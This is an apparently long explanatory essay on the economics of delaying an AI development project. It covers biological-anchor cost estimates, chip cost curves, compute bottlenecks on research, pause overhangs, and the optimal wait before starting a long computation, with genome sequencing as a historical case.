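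If the MIT brief is right, a modestly funded project could wait and end up close to the leaders. It would still not be first, and its savings would depend on others having already spent the money to get there.

### Putting a price on something nobody has built

*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, is the best-known attempt to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation, and used biology to guess how much. This method is called biological anchors. The estimates below, from Epoch AI's summary, are for training a transformative model with 2020 methods.

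| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as a brain, with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
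| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animals' computation since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that answers true-or-false questions gets feedback almost immediately, but one that manages a research project might not get any for months. Cotra measured horizons by how long a person would take to get through the same data. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

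The second half of the model estimates when someone could pay for the training run. Cotra assumed that the compute required would halve every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until computing was a million times cheaper. Spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's yearly output.

Under the medium-horizon anchor, a training run in 2020 would have needed 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP that year, so the run would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the world's yearly output. If the compute required and its price both halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls 1.74-fold a year. After 30 years it is about $18 billion, a 17 million-fold drop. This calculation ignores the model's limit on algorithmic progress. Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated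 a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### Which assumptions have failed

The model was most wrong about algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates about 200%, or 3-fold. Combined growth in compute and algorithms was about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the model's forecast of 3.6-fold.

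In the medium-horizon example, changing only the algorithmic gain, to 3-fold a year, brings the cost down to $18 billion in about 12 years (2032) instead of 30. The retrospective reports a similar result from John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition and then assumed an even slower rate. The reason was that researchers can't work directly on the cost of training a transformative model, as they can on a well-defined test, because nobody has trained one. Progress has to come from better methods for other tasks that happen to help with this one too.

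The retrospective argues that image recognition was an easy task with little left to gain, and that methods improve faster on harder tasks. That explains why the measured rate rose, but it doesn't answer Cotra's objection, because the faster rates also come from tasks that developers could work on directly.

AI progress since 2020 is better evidence against the objection. Many of today's capabilities were out of reach then, as transformative AI is now, and developers reached them by combining more compute with methods they had often developed for something else. Some of the measured savings will therefore probably carry over, but a planner can't work out how much from this evidence.

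Cotra revised other assumptions in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). In 2020, a dollar bought nearly 10 times as much computation as the report had assumed. Cotra also now thought a model could be transformative just by automating most AI research, which should need less training than automating science as a whole. Cotra now expected transformative AI around 2040 and guessed there was about a 15% chance of training it for under $10 billion.

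One correction, however, raises the estimated cost of training the largest models. The 2020 report assumed that a model 10 times larger would need about 6 times as much training data (10^0.8), but Cotra noted in the update that DeepMind's Chinchilla results implied it would need 10 times as much.

AI's progress relative to the anchors is also hard to measure. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year for six years, matching such a run with 2020 methods would take about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is past the lifetime anchor but more than 1,000-fold short of the short-horizon one. If they improved 10-fold a year, it would take 10^32 FLOP, which reaches the short-horizon anchor. AI has not yet had an effect like the industrial revolution's, so at least the lifetime anchor looks too low.

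For a decision about waiting, the spread of the anchors, from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, is a bigger problem than any one of these corrections. If costs fall 3.9-fold a year, a tenfold saving takes 1.7 years, so the highest anchor would take 22 years to become as cheap as the lowest is now. Karnofsky considered the anchors the best available method in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, but a follow-up presented them as a way to set bounds on the date rather than to pick one. They are too imprecise to give specific costs.

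### Experiments, staff and many copies

Even an accurate estimate of the final training run's cost would leave out most of a project's spending. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 expenses of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
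| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included under staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Anthropic's $4.1 billion for research and training covers experiments, failed runs and every model it trained that year. If its most expensive final run cost $500 million, which would be in line with Poleg's chart, that run accounted for about an eighth of the total. Following the leaders can also be expensive. Z.ai, which develops open-weight models that trail the leaders, spent $183 million on research and training compute in six months.

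Staff costs greatly reduce the savings from waiting, because salaries don't fall when chips improve. In the earlier illustration, three years of progress cut the cost of a training run 59-fold. Suppose the same fall applied to all of Anthropic's computing in 2025, which cost $6.8 billion. That bill would drop to about $115 million, but the $2.9 billion for staff and other costs would remain, so total spending would fall only about 3-fold. A project that waited could hire fewer people if AI could do more of the work by then.

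A pioneer also has to pay to find out how large the final run must be. If it tries a run a tenth of the size first, a hundredth before that, and so on, the smaller runs together add only 11% to the cost. Repeated attempts at full size are far more expensive. If each attempt has a one-in-two chance of success, the project will need two on average, which doubles the expected cost. A follower can avoid these costs by copying a size that is known to work.

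Then someone has to run the finished model. A single copy is unlikely to transform an economy, and Cotra assumes in her definition that many copies will run at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. A project that built its own data center would pay about $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site and $0.9 billion a year to operate it.

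The cost of running copies could be highest at the start. A developer can often get a new capability out of an existing model by letting it reason for much longer, which saves on training but makes every use expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord had stressed that users pay this cost again each time. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the burden may not last because the price of a given capability falls so quickly. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs $3,000 would cost about $20 after two years. Waiting would then save a great deal, but only for someone who already has a model that can do the task or can use another developer's.

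## Whether costs keep falling if everyone waits

A developer that plans to use other people's chips, methods or models needs those people to keep working. As long as they do, the fifth premise, that savings continue during the wait, is fairly safe. If one small country stops for three years, Nvidia will still design new chips and the leading laboratories will still run experiments. If everyone stops together, because of a treaty or because each developer is waiting for lower prices, the savings may shrink or end. How much they would shrink depends on why technologies get cheaper.

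### Time or experience

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, who predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year and in 1975 changed this to every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls at a steady rate *m*:

cost after *t* years = cost today × e^(−*m* × *t*)

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 work on the cost of airplanes. It ties cost to cumulative production, the number of units made so far:

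cost = *B* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

where *B* is a constant. Every doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is 20% if *w* is 0.32. Under Moore's law a buyer only has to wait, while under Wright's law somebody has to keep producing.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and several other formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, used it to predict later costs, and compared the predictions with the actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

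Sahal had proposed an explanation for the near tie in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*, the two laws make the same predictions, with *w* = *m* ÷ *g*. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and that the fitted values of *w* closely matched *m* ÷ *g*. Their database had too few technologies whose production sped up, stalled or fell to tell the laws apart. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again gave Wright's law only a slight advantage. The two laws' forecasts were usually off in the same direction and by similar amounts.

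Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far anyone can trust such a trend. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the yearly shocks have standard deviation *K* and the trend comes from *n* years of data, the standard deviation of a forecast *t* years ahead is

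*K* × √(*t* + *t*² ÷ *n*)

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The pattern across technologies suggests a *K* of roughly 0.3 for something that improves 49% a year, as AI chips recently have. With five years of data, a five-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of 2 to 3, against a predicted gain of about 7-fold. That is accurate enough to expect a large improvement but not to set a budget. The method also covers only technologies that were already getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear decline, including crude oil and nuclear electricity.

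The Second World War offers a better test of how changes in production affect costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) examines American military production, for which demand depended mostly on the war rather than on price. According to a summary in INET Oxford's *INET Researcher Seminar*, production rose and then declined, so the researchers could separate the effect of experience from that of time. Each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. Wartime factories are a distant comparison for AI chips, but the result makes it less plausible that costs fall only with time or only with production.

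### What a halt would do to chip prices

The recent history of AI chips can't show which law their prices follow, because sales have grown too steadily. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and that computing power per dollar grows 49% a year. With these rates, Sahal's formula gives a *w* of about 0.44, so each doubling of the total computing power ever sold would cut its price by 26%.

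The two laws predict very different results from a halt. In 2025, about 60% of Anthropic's computing budget went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. A halt that spared existing products might therefore cut chip orders by roughly 60% at first. The table shows how much more computing a dollar would buy after three years in that case and in three others. The last column assumes that time and experience each account for half of the improvement, as in the wartime study.

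| Chip sales during the halt | Moore's law | Wright's law | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Stay at the present level | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Fall by 60% and stay there | 3.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Stop | 3.3-fold | No gain | 1.8-fold |

These figures are only illustrative, and they probably overstate the damage under Wright's law, because the companies that make AI chips also learn from making chips for phones and laptops. On the mixed assumption, a halt that cut orders by 60% would still leave a little under two-thirds of the expected hardware gain.

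### Research without more computing

Most of the fall in training costs has come from better methods and data, so whether costs keep falling during a halt depends largely on how the halt affects research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several inputs that could hold research back: human labor, data, and the computing used for experiments, training, and running AI systems that do research. A ban on larger training runs would leave the labor in place but restrict some of the computing. Economists have tried to estimate how well more labor could make up for less computing.

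The usual measure of how easily researchers can replace computing, or one input can replace another, is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing. If it is below 1, the amount of computing limits how fast research can go, however many researchers work on it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate of 2.58 suggests that companies can easily substitute labor and computing for each other.

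However, researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than computing as such. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each FLOP became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

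Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is doubtful because accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if total computing were the right measure.

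Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts instead from other industries, where an elasticity of about 0.7 is typical of American manufacturing. It uses the standard formula

research speed = [½ × *K*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *K* is computing, *L* is labor, and the elasticity equals 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*). If both inputs start at 1 and *ρ* is negative, then as labor grows without limit the speed approaches 2^(1/|*ρ*|). An elasticity of 0.7 puts *ρ* at about −0.4 and the ceiling at about 6 times the present speed. At a *ρ* of −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times.

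Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited expert labor could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and tune every part of the system. It also points out that more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed down. Forethought concludes that large experiments can't have been essential.

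That is a good reply to the near-zero elasticity, but part of the measured progress may have come from training runs getting larger, through improvements that help more at larger scale. In that case, halting that growth would reduce the measured gains even if researchers kept finding ideas at the same rate. Some ideas also can't be judged at small scale. Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Josephson similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most take the most computing to find and validate.

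Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give figures that make it possible to estimate the effect of a freeze. They put the growth of OpenAI's computing at 1.3 a year and of its staff at 0.85, both as natural logarithms, and computing's share of research costs at about two-thirds. Total research input then grew by

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

a year, while software efficiency grew by about 1.1, or 3-fold. The ratio of output to input, which economists call the returns to research, is 0.96. If computing stopped growing but staff did not, input would grow by only 0.28 a year. In the long run, efficiency would grow by about 0.27 a year, or 1.3-fold instead of 3-fold.

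The slowdown would be gradual, because the same researchers with the same chips would keep finding improvements, but with more difficulty as the easy ones ran out. The calculation leaves out universities and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI also uses, and assumes that human researchers do the work.

If AI does the research, better software could supply more researchers on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that progress might then speed up without new hardware. This requires returns to research above 1, which its estimates support, but those estimates treat research effort as a single input. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing makes up two-thirds of that input and stays fixed, the effective returns fall to a third of their original value, which puts all their estimates below 1. Ho later guessed that efficiency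 improves 10-fold a year rather than 3-fold. That would raise the estimate of 0.96 to about 2.0, but a third of that is 0.67, which is still below 1.

The two sides disagree more about the arguments than about the odds. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI research will at some point raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of a similar gain. Tadepalli's October model also covers AI that improves itself, but it leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which Tadepalli warns could hold progress back. So a freeze on computing would probably slow the savings from better methods considerably, but a halt that let AI systems keep doing research might not slow them at all.

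### Whether a pause stores up a jump

If costs kept falling during a pause, this would create a different problem, called an overhang. An overhang is a stock of cheap computing power or known methods that nobody has yet used. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on more capable AI. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can train far larger models as soon as it ends, and capabilities jump back toward their old trend. Safety researchers would have had no time to work with the models in between. *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argues that a pause would make a "fast takeoff" more likely, in which one or a few AIs suddenly become much more capable than the rest.

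A reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last at running models. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing. At 49% growth a year, the same money would buy only 3.3 times as much computing for training after three years, even if the pause didn't affect chip sales. But developers might not need to buy new chips, because if the pause covered only large training runs, companies could keep installing chips to serve customers and switch them to training the day it ended. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would rise 36-fold in three years.

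The usual reply is that capacity would not keep growing like that. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPUs, so AI Impacts expects chips to improve more slowly during a pause. *Against argument from overhang risk* adds that chipmakers let a shortage develop even during a boom, which suggests they would invest even more cautiously if their largest customers cut back. Investors and researchers might also move to other fields, and the researchers would be slow to return.

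Other technologies give the overhang argument little support. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that an outside event interrupted and that later caught up quickly. The closest match was the land speed record, which stood still from 1939 to 1947 and rose little until 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Cars with jet engines then broke the record repeatedly for two years, but it never quite returned to its old trend. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up fully, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next design needed three changes to work at the same time. One commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* suggested the US navy between the world wars as an example, although no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

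Examples may be lacking partly because few bans end cleanly. American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them the next year under strict guidelines, some of which remain. In nuclear power, too, the progress lost to an interruption was not automatically recovered. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would bring construction costs back to their 1960s level, not to the lower level they would have reached by now if the 1960s trend had continued.

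Past technologies may still be a poor guide to AI. A reader at AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing, which gets cheaper anyway. If so, the land speed record is the most relevant case, because cars depended on engines that another industry paid for. But AI companies pay for much of their own hardware, so a broad halt would leave less of a stockpile. A ban on only large training runs would leave more if AI products still sold well.

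The overhang and the reward for waiting therefore tend to rise and fall together. Anyone who argues that a worldwide pause would be dangerous because chips and methods will keep improving has to accept that a project could save money by starting after it. But nobody can promise large savings from waiting while also arguing that a pause would deprive chipmakers and researchers of money.

### Waiting for others to pay

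Research that makes a system cheaper to build can create a free-rider problem, in which each party would benefit from work that it prefers to leave to others. Suppose two countries would each have to spend $10 billion to build the same system today, and $4 billion of research would cut the price to $3 billion for both. A country that pays for the research spends $7 billion in all, and one that waits spends $3 billion. Each would rather the other paid, but if neither does, the price stays at $10 billion, so each still has a reason to pay if the other won't. If the research costs $9 billion instead, a country that pays for it alone spends $12 billion, so neither will, even though the research would save the two countries a combined $14 billion on construction.

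The leading companies now pay for much of this work because they expect to earn money from better models before others catch up. Their work also helps their rivals, and they benefit from work done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI often draws on academic research, and that language models use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and owe much to computer vision research. Companies have less incentive to pay if followers catch up too quickly. They can protect that incentive by publishing less, which also leaves latecomers with less research to use.

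Waiting is therefore a better plan for a small participant than for a large one. If a country with 1% of the world's AI spending stops, the other 99% continues and prices hardly change. The United States has received 72% of new AI computing power since 2022. If it stopped buying chips and running experiments to resume later at lower cost, it would withdraw much of the spending that was expected to lower that cost.

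## When a later start finishes sooner

As long as other people keep paying for better chips and methods, a project that waits will pay less. The sixth premise is that it will also finish earlier. Whether it does depends mainly on how long the work would take if it began today.

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* whether a researcher with a long calculation should buy a computer now or wait for a faster one. They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, and that the researcher keeps one machine until the calculation is done. A calculation that takes 40 months on today's machine takes only about 15 on one bought 25 months later, so it finishes at about the same time either way. With a shorter wait, it would finish sooner. A calculation that takes 41.2 months today finishes soonest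 if the researcher waits a year and then computes for 26 months, which is about three months faster than starting now. But if a calculation takes less than 26 months today, any wait makes it finish later. *Simulations* (2012) applied the same reasoning to scientific simulations, but warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

Kennedy (2006) asked the same question about starships in *Interstellar Travel*, because a faster ship that leaves later may overtake one that leaves too early. At 150 kilometers a second, a ship would take 12,000 years to cover the six light-years to Barnard's Star. The spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's calculation that if speeds double every 100 years, a ship that leaves in 690 years will make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. In the passage that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) reproduces, the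 best plan is to leave after about 635 years in a slower ship that takes 145, and arrive ten years sooner. Leaving any later means arriving later, even though the ship is faster.

### The rule for a fixed task

The same formula covers computers and starships. Suppose a task would take *D* years with today's chips and methods, and the project can afford the same value of chips whenever it starts. If speed grows at a rate *g*, then after *S* years the same money does the work e^(*g* × *S*) times as fast. A project that starts then finishes after

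*S* + *D* × e^(−*g* × *S*) years.

Waiting one more day costs a day, but it also shortens the run by *g* days for every year the run would take. Waiting therefore pays only while the run would still take longer than 1/*g* years. In terms of calculus, the finish is earliest when the derivative of the formula is zero:

1 − *g* × *D* × e^(−*g* × *S*) = 0

Solving for *S* gives the best wait:

*S* = ln(*g* × *D*) ÷ *g*

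If *D* is less than 1/*g*, the result is negative, so the project should start at once. If *D* is greater, the project should wait until the run would take exactly 1/*g* years. 1/*g* is 26 months in Gottbrath and colleagues' paper and 145 years in Kennedy's.

Suppose AI methods improve 3-fold a year and hardware improves by about a third. Then *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.33, or about 1.38, and the threshold is 8.7 months.

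| Length if started today | Best wait | Finish | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months | None |
| 1 year | 2.8 months | 11.5 months | About 2 weeks |
| 2 years | 8.8 months | 17.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 7.4 years |
| 100 years | 3.6 years | 4.3 years | 95.7 years |

Waiting hardly helps with a one-year task, but it makes a ten-year task finish more than seven years earlier. Faster progress lowers the threshold above which waiting helps. If methods improve 10-fold a year, Ho's best guess, the threshold falls to 4.6 months, and a ten-year task finishes soonest, 1.6 years from now, if it starts in 1.3 years. If only hardware improves, the threshold is 3.6 years, and the best time to start a ten-year task is in 3.7 years, which means finishing 7.2 years from now.

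Nobody knows *D* for transformative AI. The best wait depends only weakly on it, since making the task ten times as long adds only 1.7 years to the wait at the 3-fold rate. Cotra's biological anchors still differ too much for the formula to give a useful date.

The rate also has to describe progress on the project's own task. A planner who applies a catch-up rate to a capability nobody has reached may delay a six-month task that should start now.

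### When progress is uneven

Progress can also slow down during the wait. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, considered an extreme case, in which ships can't go faster than light. From an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe, top speeds doubled about every 15 years. If that continued, a traveler facing a 100-year trip at today's speed would arrive soonest by waiting 33.1 years. Accounting for the light-speed limit shortens the best wait only slightly, to 32.8 years in Heller's example, because the ship leaving then would still be much slower than light.

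In AI, a slowdown could come much sooner. Suppose methods stop improving after one year and only hardware continues to get better. The developer with the ten-year task should then start at the one-year mark, and will finish 3.5 years from now. If it waits 1.9 years as originally planned, it will finish 3.9 years from now, so misjudging the slowdown delays it by about four months. That delay is small compared with starting today and taking ten years.

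Hardware also improves in jumps, when a new generation of chips arrives. If a chip *k* times as fast for the same money will arrive in *w* years, a developer who waits for it will finish sooner when *D* is greater than *w* × *k* ÷ (*k* − 1). For example, waiting six months for a chip twice as fast saves time if the task would take more than a year on today's chips. Between releases, a developer who waits gains only from better methods.

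### Working back from a deadline

In their model of the longest useful training run, Sevilla and colleagues fix the deadline instead of the task. A developer has a given budget and must finish by time *T*. The developer chooses the start, *S*, that fits in the most computing before then. If today's chips would perform *H* FLOP a year for the budget, the total is

FLOP by the deadline = *H* × e^(*g* × *S*) × (*T* − *S*)

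A developer who starts later gets better chips but has less time to use them. Setting the derivative to zero gives *g* × (*T* − *S*) = 1, so the best run lasts 1/*g* years, the same threshold as before. If only hardware improves, at the rate assumed in 2022, the best run lasts 3.6 years. A developer with a 2030 deadline should then have started training in mid-2026.

Sevilla and colleagues treat 1/*g* as an upper limit on the length of training runs in general. Laboratories start runs at different times, and among those that finish in the same quarter, the one whose run was closest to the best length will have used the most computing per dollar. Laboratories that train for much longer than that will release models that others have already surpassed.

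The limit depends on what else improves and on whether the developer can add chips during the run.

| What improves over time | Chips fixed at the start | Chips added during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, methods and budget | 6.5 months | 10.2 months |

A developer with a fixed budget gains nothing from being able to add chips later, because it does best to spend all the money at one time. If the budget grows but the chips are fixed at the start, the developer has a strong reason to wait for more money. That reason disappears if the developer can start now and buy more chips as income arrives, so the limit returns to 3.6 years.

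The 10.2 months in the last row is a correction from May 2026. The report's headline figure of 14 to 15 months comes from the second row, where the budget doesn't grow. When all three improve, a developer that starts early can still buy new chips later, but may have to keep training with the old method. If the budget grows quickly, most of the chips arrive late, and the developer does much of its computing with an outdated method.

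*Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025) updated the second row with rates of 3-fold a year for methods and 1.35-fold for hardware, which lowered the limit to 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. It left out growing budgets because developers can probably add new chips during a run. The later correction suggests that this isn't reason enough. With the paper's rates and the 2022 figure for budget growth, the corrected formula gives about 6.6 months.

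They also found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, so developers that reach the limit will need more chips to keep compute growing as fast.

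### Whether developers plan this way

In 2023, a project pairing Epoch AI researchers with Harvard students tested the model against real training runs. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* started with 746 runs, but only 95 had enough information to use. The longest lasted six months (4,320 hours), which ruled out only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the rates the test used.

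The data gave little support to the reasoning behind the limit. Developers used chips that were on average 2.5 years old, with about half the performance per dollar of the best available. If developers had been delaying runs to get better chips, the longer runs in a given year should have used worse ones. This pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs, and it did not appear among the largest runs. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that progress in hardware and software was too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it. The study put the chance that the model misdescribes past decisions at over 95%, but found the limits themselves plausible.

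In a reply to *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, one of Epoch AI's researchers agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. The researcher still expected a limit of around a year on training runs to hold roughly, as long as progress continued at recent rates.

The reply seems right that a limit can hold even if nobody plans by it. A two-year run would probably be obsolete when it finished, whatever its developers thought. But the data can't confirm the limit either, because most runs end long before they reach it. The researcher said that recent large runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3, lasted up to 90 days. That is below the threshold at which waiting helps, even if methods improve 10-fold a year. A developer that can already finish training in three months has no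 reason to expect to finish sooner by starting later.

### Renting and upgrading

So far, the project has had to keep the chips and methods it starts with. If it could adopt every improvement at once, its speed would grow throughout the run, and it would finish after

ln(1 + *g* × *D*) ÷ *g* years.

At the 3-fold rate, a project that can upgrade freely finishes the ten-year task in just under two years, about eight months earlier than with the best wait. Such a project never finishes sooner by waiting, however long its task, but it pays for more computing if it starts right away.

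Sevilla and colleagues did not study renters in depth, but they noted that a project renting its chips has a strong reason to wait until close to the deadline and then train very briefly on many chips. Suppose a training run would cost $10 billion today and the project can spend $1 billion a year on rent. If the cost falls at the same rate as before, four possible plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Finish | Total rent |
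|---|---|---|
| Start now and never upgrade | 10 years | $10 billion |
| Wait 1.9 years, then never upgrade | 2.6 years | $0.7 billion |
| Start now and upgrade continuously | 2.0 years | $2.0 billion |
| Save the money, then rent everything at once | 1.4 years | $1.4 billion |

A project finishes earliest by saving up, because every dollar then goes to the newest chips and methods. But it also needs an enormous amount of computing for a short time. Spending $1.4 billion in one week means renting at a rate of over $70 billion a year, well above Anthropic's recent spending on all its computing. Saving up works much better for a smaller run, which takes up little of the available capacity.

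Upgrading during a run is also harder in practice than in the formula. A developer can save an unfinished model and continue training it on new chips, but the new chips may have more memory or work best with different number formats, so a model designed for the old chips may use them poorly. Switching to a new network design often means restarting training.

OpenAI saw this with its program for the team video game Dota 2, which its engineers kept modifying as it trained. When they later trained a new version from scratch with the final code and settings, it needed 20% as much training to win 98% of its games against the old one. But OpenAI had learned what the final code should be by training the first version, so the result is not a clear argument for starting late.

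### A late start in genetics

The race to read the human genome, the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA, included a late entrant with a faster method. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year program expected to cost about $3 billion. It had read less than 15% of the genome when a competitor appeared, according to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private venture, soon named Celera, that planned to finish within three years, four years ahead of the public project.

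The public project first mapped pieces of DNA and then read each one. Celera broke up the whole genome at random, read the fragments, and used computers to reassemble them from their overlaps. Weitzman reports in *The Celera paper* that Celera's reading took nine months with 300 automatic machines. Both teams released drafts on June 26, 2000, although the public project had started eight years before Celera.

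But the public project sped up too. In September 1998 it moved its final deadline from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft for 2001. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* described this as a response to the private venture. The public project's managers credited a year and a half of planning, though the new draft deadline was roughly the same as Celera's. Either way, the public project could adopt new machines and change its plan partway through, so starting in 1990 didn't tie it to that year's technology.

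The project had also put off reading most of the human DNA. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), a statement by the American institute that led the work, says that large-scale reading of human DNA had only recently begun, once better technology and lower costs made it feasible. Until then, the project had prepared by mapping the genome, developing technology and reading the DNA of simpler organisms.

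Celera combined its own data with the public project's, which anyone could use. Venter also had earlier experience in the field. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the project, he and his colleagues announced in 1991 that they had read fragments of hundreds of human genes.

Celera and the public project also tied only on a draft. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the public draft still had about 150,000 gaps, and the project worked for almost three more years to reduce them to fewer than 400. The project finished two and a half years ahead of its original deadline, for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Celera is good evidence that a late start with a better method can catch up, but weaker evidence that a project can wait through the early years, because Celera benefited from the work others did during that time.

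### What a project can't get by waiting

Chips get cheaper while a project waits, but the project still has to build a data center, connect it to the power grid and train a team. If it does none of this work during the wait, it can lose everything it gained by waiting, even if it waited the best length of time.

Suppose the ten-year computing task also needs two years of preparation before training can begin. If the project starts preparing now, it can start training in two years, very close to the best moment, and finish after 2.6 years. If it waits 1.9 years before preparing, it can't start training until year 3.9 and finishes just before the end of year four. When preparation takes about as long as the best wait, the project should start preparing immediately.

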